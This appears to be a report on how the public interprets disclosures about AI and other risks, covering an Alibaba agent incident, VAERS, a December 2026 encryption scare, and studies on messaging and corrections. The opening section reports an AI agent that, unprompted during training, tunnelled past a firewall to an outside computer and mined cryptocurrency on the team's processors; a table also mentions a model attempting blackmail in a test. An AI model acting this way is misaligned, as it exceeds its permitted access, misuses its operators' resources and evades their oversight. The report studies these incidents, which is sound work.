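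The researchers first suspected a badly configured server or an intruder. But the alerts kept coming, and when they compared the times with their logs, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code. An agent had opened a connection from inside Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer, using a type of connection that can let someone get past a firewall. The team's processors had also been mining cryptocurrency. The researchers wrote that no prompt had included instructions to do either.

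Few people noticed the passage until early March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X. He called it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report", according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). On 7 March, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) called *Let It Flow* "a new research paper", though it had been public for at least nine weeks.

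*Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor that searches the press for AI incidents, has the same date as the Axios article. The entry's automated explanation of why the case qualifies cites an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot. The software probably picked this up from the Axios article, which mentioned such a lawsuit further down the page.

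Once people noticed the passage, some read too much into it. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that money and computing power would help it complete its tasks. The researchers had written only that the behaviours were "instrumental side effects" of training, and they gave no evidence about what the agent was trying to achieve. A later post on X, apparently from Alibaba, gave a much tamer account. It said that a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to have something suspicious to find, all inside a sealed test environment. This account is hard to reconcile with a connection to an outside computer, and outsiders don't have the logs they would need to check it.

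The team wasn't hiding anything. It ended the passage by asking for "sustained community attention to this phenomenon". It would probably have got that attention in December if it had put one sentence about the incident in the abstract or sent a short report to a public incident database.

### 3,362 deaths in a vaccine database

People can also misunderstand a record that is easy to find. Since 1990 the American government has run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a database of health problems that followed a vaccination. Anyone can file a report or search the database. The person filing doesn't need to believe that the vaccine caused the problem, and officials don't establish the cause before they publish the report. An anaesthetist named James Laidler once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the system accepted his report.

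In May 2021 the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine in about four months. He had the number of reports about right. But by then well over 100 million Americans had received at least one dose, and in 2019, before the pandemic, about 0.87% of Americans died. At that rate, around 16,700 of every 100 million people die in an average week. Thousands of people would have died within days of a dose even if the vaccines were harmless. Federal rules also required anyone who gave a COVID-19 vaccine to report later deaths they learned of, whatever the cause.

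The figure couldn't show that the vaccines were safe either, because nobody knew what share of deaths had led to a report.

VAERS is good at detecting unusual patterns, which investigators then check against other medical records. In 1999 it received reports of a rare bowel obstruction in babies who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. Further studies confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. In April 2021, regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after only six reports of a clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients, because the disorder hardly ever occurs otherwise.

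A public record of AI near misses would be useful to specialists but easy to misread. Journalists would rank developers by number of reports, even though a high count may only mean that a developer's staff report more of what they see.

### The cryptography scare of December 2026

VAERS gives people thousands of raw reports with very little context. In the first week of December 2026, the public had the opposite problem, a series of official warnings with almost no facts behind them. Caputo and colleagues trace the confusion to rumours the week before that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem that bears on encryption. Several announcements followed within six days.

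| Date | Who spoke | What they said | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers | How much this mattered in practice; outside cryptographers said the attack was impractical |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) | AI companies had reported discoveries that affected encryption already in use | What the discoveries were, and whether they included Monday's |
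| 2 December | The NSA and two other US bodies | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" | Whether there was a narrower one |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery was new, valid and separate from Monday's research | Which algorithms it affected, and whether an attacker would need a quantum computer |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found weaknesses separately; the post-quantum standards were unaffected | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates |

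The two statements of 2 December are compatible, although Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the US government. Replacing the encryption in a large network takes years, so an agency can sensibly tell people to hurry even if nobody can exploit the flaw yet. But explaining this in the same statement would have helped.

Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, did explain it the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he told journalists people "should not worry about their bank account security" and that automatic updates would protect most of them. He also warned organisations that they must meet the existing upgrade deadlines, which run to the end of 2030 for the most important systems. Whitehouse revealed no more about the flaw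 than the NSA had, except that it was separate from Anthropic's research. His briefing was still much more useful to ordinary readers because it told them they needed to do very little.

Meanwhile, other people were supplying the missing details. On the evening of 2 December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told his followers to assume that the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common types of encryption. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to authorise payments. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell from about $59,300 shortly after the posts to nearly $50,900 the next morning, a drop of 14%.

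"Assume" is reasonable advice to an engineer planning upgrades, because the engineer loses little by preparing for the worst. An investor who took it as news that Bitcoin's encryption had a flaw inferred more than Prince had established.

On 3 December the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). This was good news for banks but did little to reassure Bitcoin's owners, since Bitcoin doesn't use RSA. It may even have made them more nervous, because anyone who believed the report could rule out RSA-2048 and have more reason to suspect elliptic curves, which Bitcoin does use. By early on 5 December Bitcoin had fallen below $41,000, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest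 weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI came out later that day, so it can't have caused the crash, though their silence until then may have contributed. The companies still have a good reason not to name the algorithms. Only a few types of encryption are in wide use, and if the companies declared them safe one by one, everybody would soon know which one was left. Anthropic did write that both companies had brought forward the switch of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027". Because this is expensive, it is a substantial clue to how seriously they take the problem, and more convincing than just calling it serious.

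Bitcoin's price is a poor measure of what the public believed. Roughly half of its decline since 4 November came before Prince's posts. The sellers may also have understood the situation well. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 Bitcoin forecast because the network has no central authority to order an upgrade and so might upgrade slowly. A trader who agreed had a reason to sell even if nobody could yet break Bitcoin's cryptography. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) cites an analyst who likewise describes the price as a bet on whether Bitcoin's developers will finish the upgrade before quantum computers arrive.

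*AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) describes the episode as part of an increasingly familiar pattern. The British agency has confirmed that this discovery is real, unlike the boy's false alarms in the fable. But people who see alarming headlines followed by official reassurance may well take less notice of the next warning, whoever was right.

### Telling people what the experts think

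Experiments on climate change and vaccines are a better guide than market prices to how much information can change people's beliefs. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a test of a popular message, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. They recruited 10,527 people online in 27 countries and showed the message to only some of them.

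The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If the effect were zero, the typical person who saw the message would rank above 50% of those who didn't.

| What the researchers asked about | Effect in standard deviations | Share of the other group that the typical reader scored above |
|---|---|---|
| How many climate scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
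| Beliefs about climate change itself | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52 to 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People readily changed their estimate of what scientists think but changed their own beliefs much less, and the last two effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Telling a second group that 88% of climate scientists also consider climate change a crisis had no additional effect. The messages worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less, probably because more of them had underestimated the agreement among scientists.

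Learning what experts thought changed people's behaviour in a Czech experiment. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors in 2021 and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. In a representative sample of 2,101 members of the public, the most common guess at this share was 50%. The researchers told a random part of the sample the true figure, and vaccination in that group rose by about four percentage points, a difference that lasted for the nine months of the study. People could act on this information by getting vaccinated, whereas a voter who learns what AI engineers think has no equally simple step to take.

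The Czech researchers could also quote a survey of the profession, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* counts only those who chose to sign. AI researchers also agree much less than Czech doctors did. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. An honest message about that survey would have to report that researchers are split. Practitioners might agree more on narrower questions, such as whether a company should say publicly when it has cut a safety test short, and a survey could show whether they do.

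### Corrections, and who makes them

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested more than 10,000 Americans on 52 political claims and found that correcting people hardly ever made them cling harder to a false belief, a reaction researchers used to worry about. In a later study, they tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa. The fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

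The effects of corrections don't always last long. John Carey and colleagues found that fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada worked at first, but the improvement disappeared by later rounds of the survey, even among people who had seen the corrections repeatedly. So if a newspaper reports that an AI company has misdescribed its tests, many readers will probably believe it that day, but it is much less certain that they will remember it at the next election.

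Whether people believe a claim depends partly on who makes it. During the American debate over health-care reform, a rumour spread that officials on "death panels" would decide which elderly patients deserved treatment. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested several corrections and found that the most effective came from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the reform and had no reason to defend it. By the same logic, an AI company's admission of fault should be more convincing than its reassurance, and criticism from an employee who still hopes for a career there should be more convincing than criticism from a rival.

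People with a conflict of interest are often told to disclose it, as METR does when it reports that AI companies give it free use of their models. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how readers respond to such disclosures. They sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, some rigorous and some careless, and varied the stated funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the funder was a drug company as when it was the government. The doctors marked down rigorous industry-funded trials as much as careless ones. Readers could discount a good audit of an AI company in the same way if they look only at who paid for it.

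Declaring a conflict can also fail to protect the reader. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar, with advice from somebody who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. On average, they suggested about $20 when they kept their incentive secret and about $24 when they had to reveal it, perhaps because they felt the listener had been warned. Guessers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who weren't told.

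The doctors and the students may have behaved differently because doctors have heard for years about biased drug trials, while the students did not know how much to discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. Most people reading about AI are probably closer to the students. An auditor could help them by saying what difference its conflict might have made, for example which findings the company asked it to soften.

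### What polls can detect

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | 52% | Leading researchers and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction |
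| August 2024 | 51% | The press revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, and insiders signed the "Right to Warn" letter |
| June 2025 | 50% | Anthropic disclosed that its model had tried blackmail in a test |

The one large change in public concern about AI in daily life came in the months when millions of people first used a chatbot and AI was constantly in the news. The disclosures of 2024 and 2025 had no visible effect on it. People may still have learned from them, since a person can learn that OpenAI silenced its former staff without becoming more or less concerned.

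Polls are also too imprecise to measure a disclosure's effect on public opinion. Suppose one adult in 50 reads about a shortened safety test, and one in ten of those readers changes her answer to a poll question. The national result moves by 0.2 percentage points. Two polls of 5,000 people each can't reliably detect a change of less than about two points, and each would need around half a million people to detect this one. The disclosure could still matter a great deal if the few readers included the legislators drafting a bill.

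Before-and-after polls from 2026 would be especially hard to interpret. OpenAI admitted responsibility over Hugging Face on 21 July, and *Pacing the Frontier* came out the same month, so a change in opinion between June and September could be due to either, or to something else. A pollster who happened to be interviewing people on 21 July could better measure the effect of OpenAI's admission by comparing answers from just before and just after the news.

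### One finding, four messengers

Researchers can make sure that everybody in an experiment reads the news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this with headlines about AI and 10,800 people, and found that headlines about catastrophic risks made readers more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Their experiment varied the message, but to compare the ways insiders can share what they know, researchers would need to keep the message the same and vary who delivers it.

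The researchers could use the engineer's finding and randomly assign participants to nine groups. Four groups would read that an AI developer had planned ten days of hacking tests and completed four. Each would be given a different source for this: the company itself, an outside reviewer, an anonymous employee or a public agency. Four other groups would read, from the same sources, that the company had completed all ten days. Both versions are needed because people may believe a company's bad news but doubt its good news, and an average of the two would hide that. The ninth group would read nothing. The developer would have to be fictional, and the researchers would tell participants so at the end.

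A study needs more people to detect a smaller effect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people. An effect of 0.47, like the change in beliefs about what climate scientists think, would take 71 people per group. An effect of 0.10, the largest change in people's own beliefs about the climate, would take about 1,570 per group, or roughly 14,000 for all nine groups.

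Afterwards, participants would estimate how many of the company's last ten safety tests had run to their planned end. The researchers would have written the company's full record in advance, so they could see whether the information had made people more accurate or had only changed their minds. Suppose eight of the ten tests had finished. If people who read nothing guess nine on average, and people who read about the shortened test guess three, then the people who read a true report are much further from the truth. Adding a sentence on how many of the other tests had finished might prevent this, and the researchers could check by giving that sentence to half of each group.

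The researchers should ask again two weeks later, since some corrections fade. They could also show a separate set of participants a page of ten headlines, including one about the shortened test, and count how many people click on that headline under each messenger's name. People might trust an outside reviewer most but be least likely to click on the headline with the reviewer's name.
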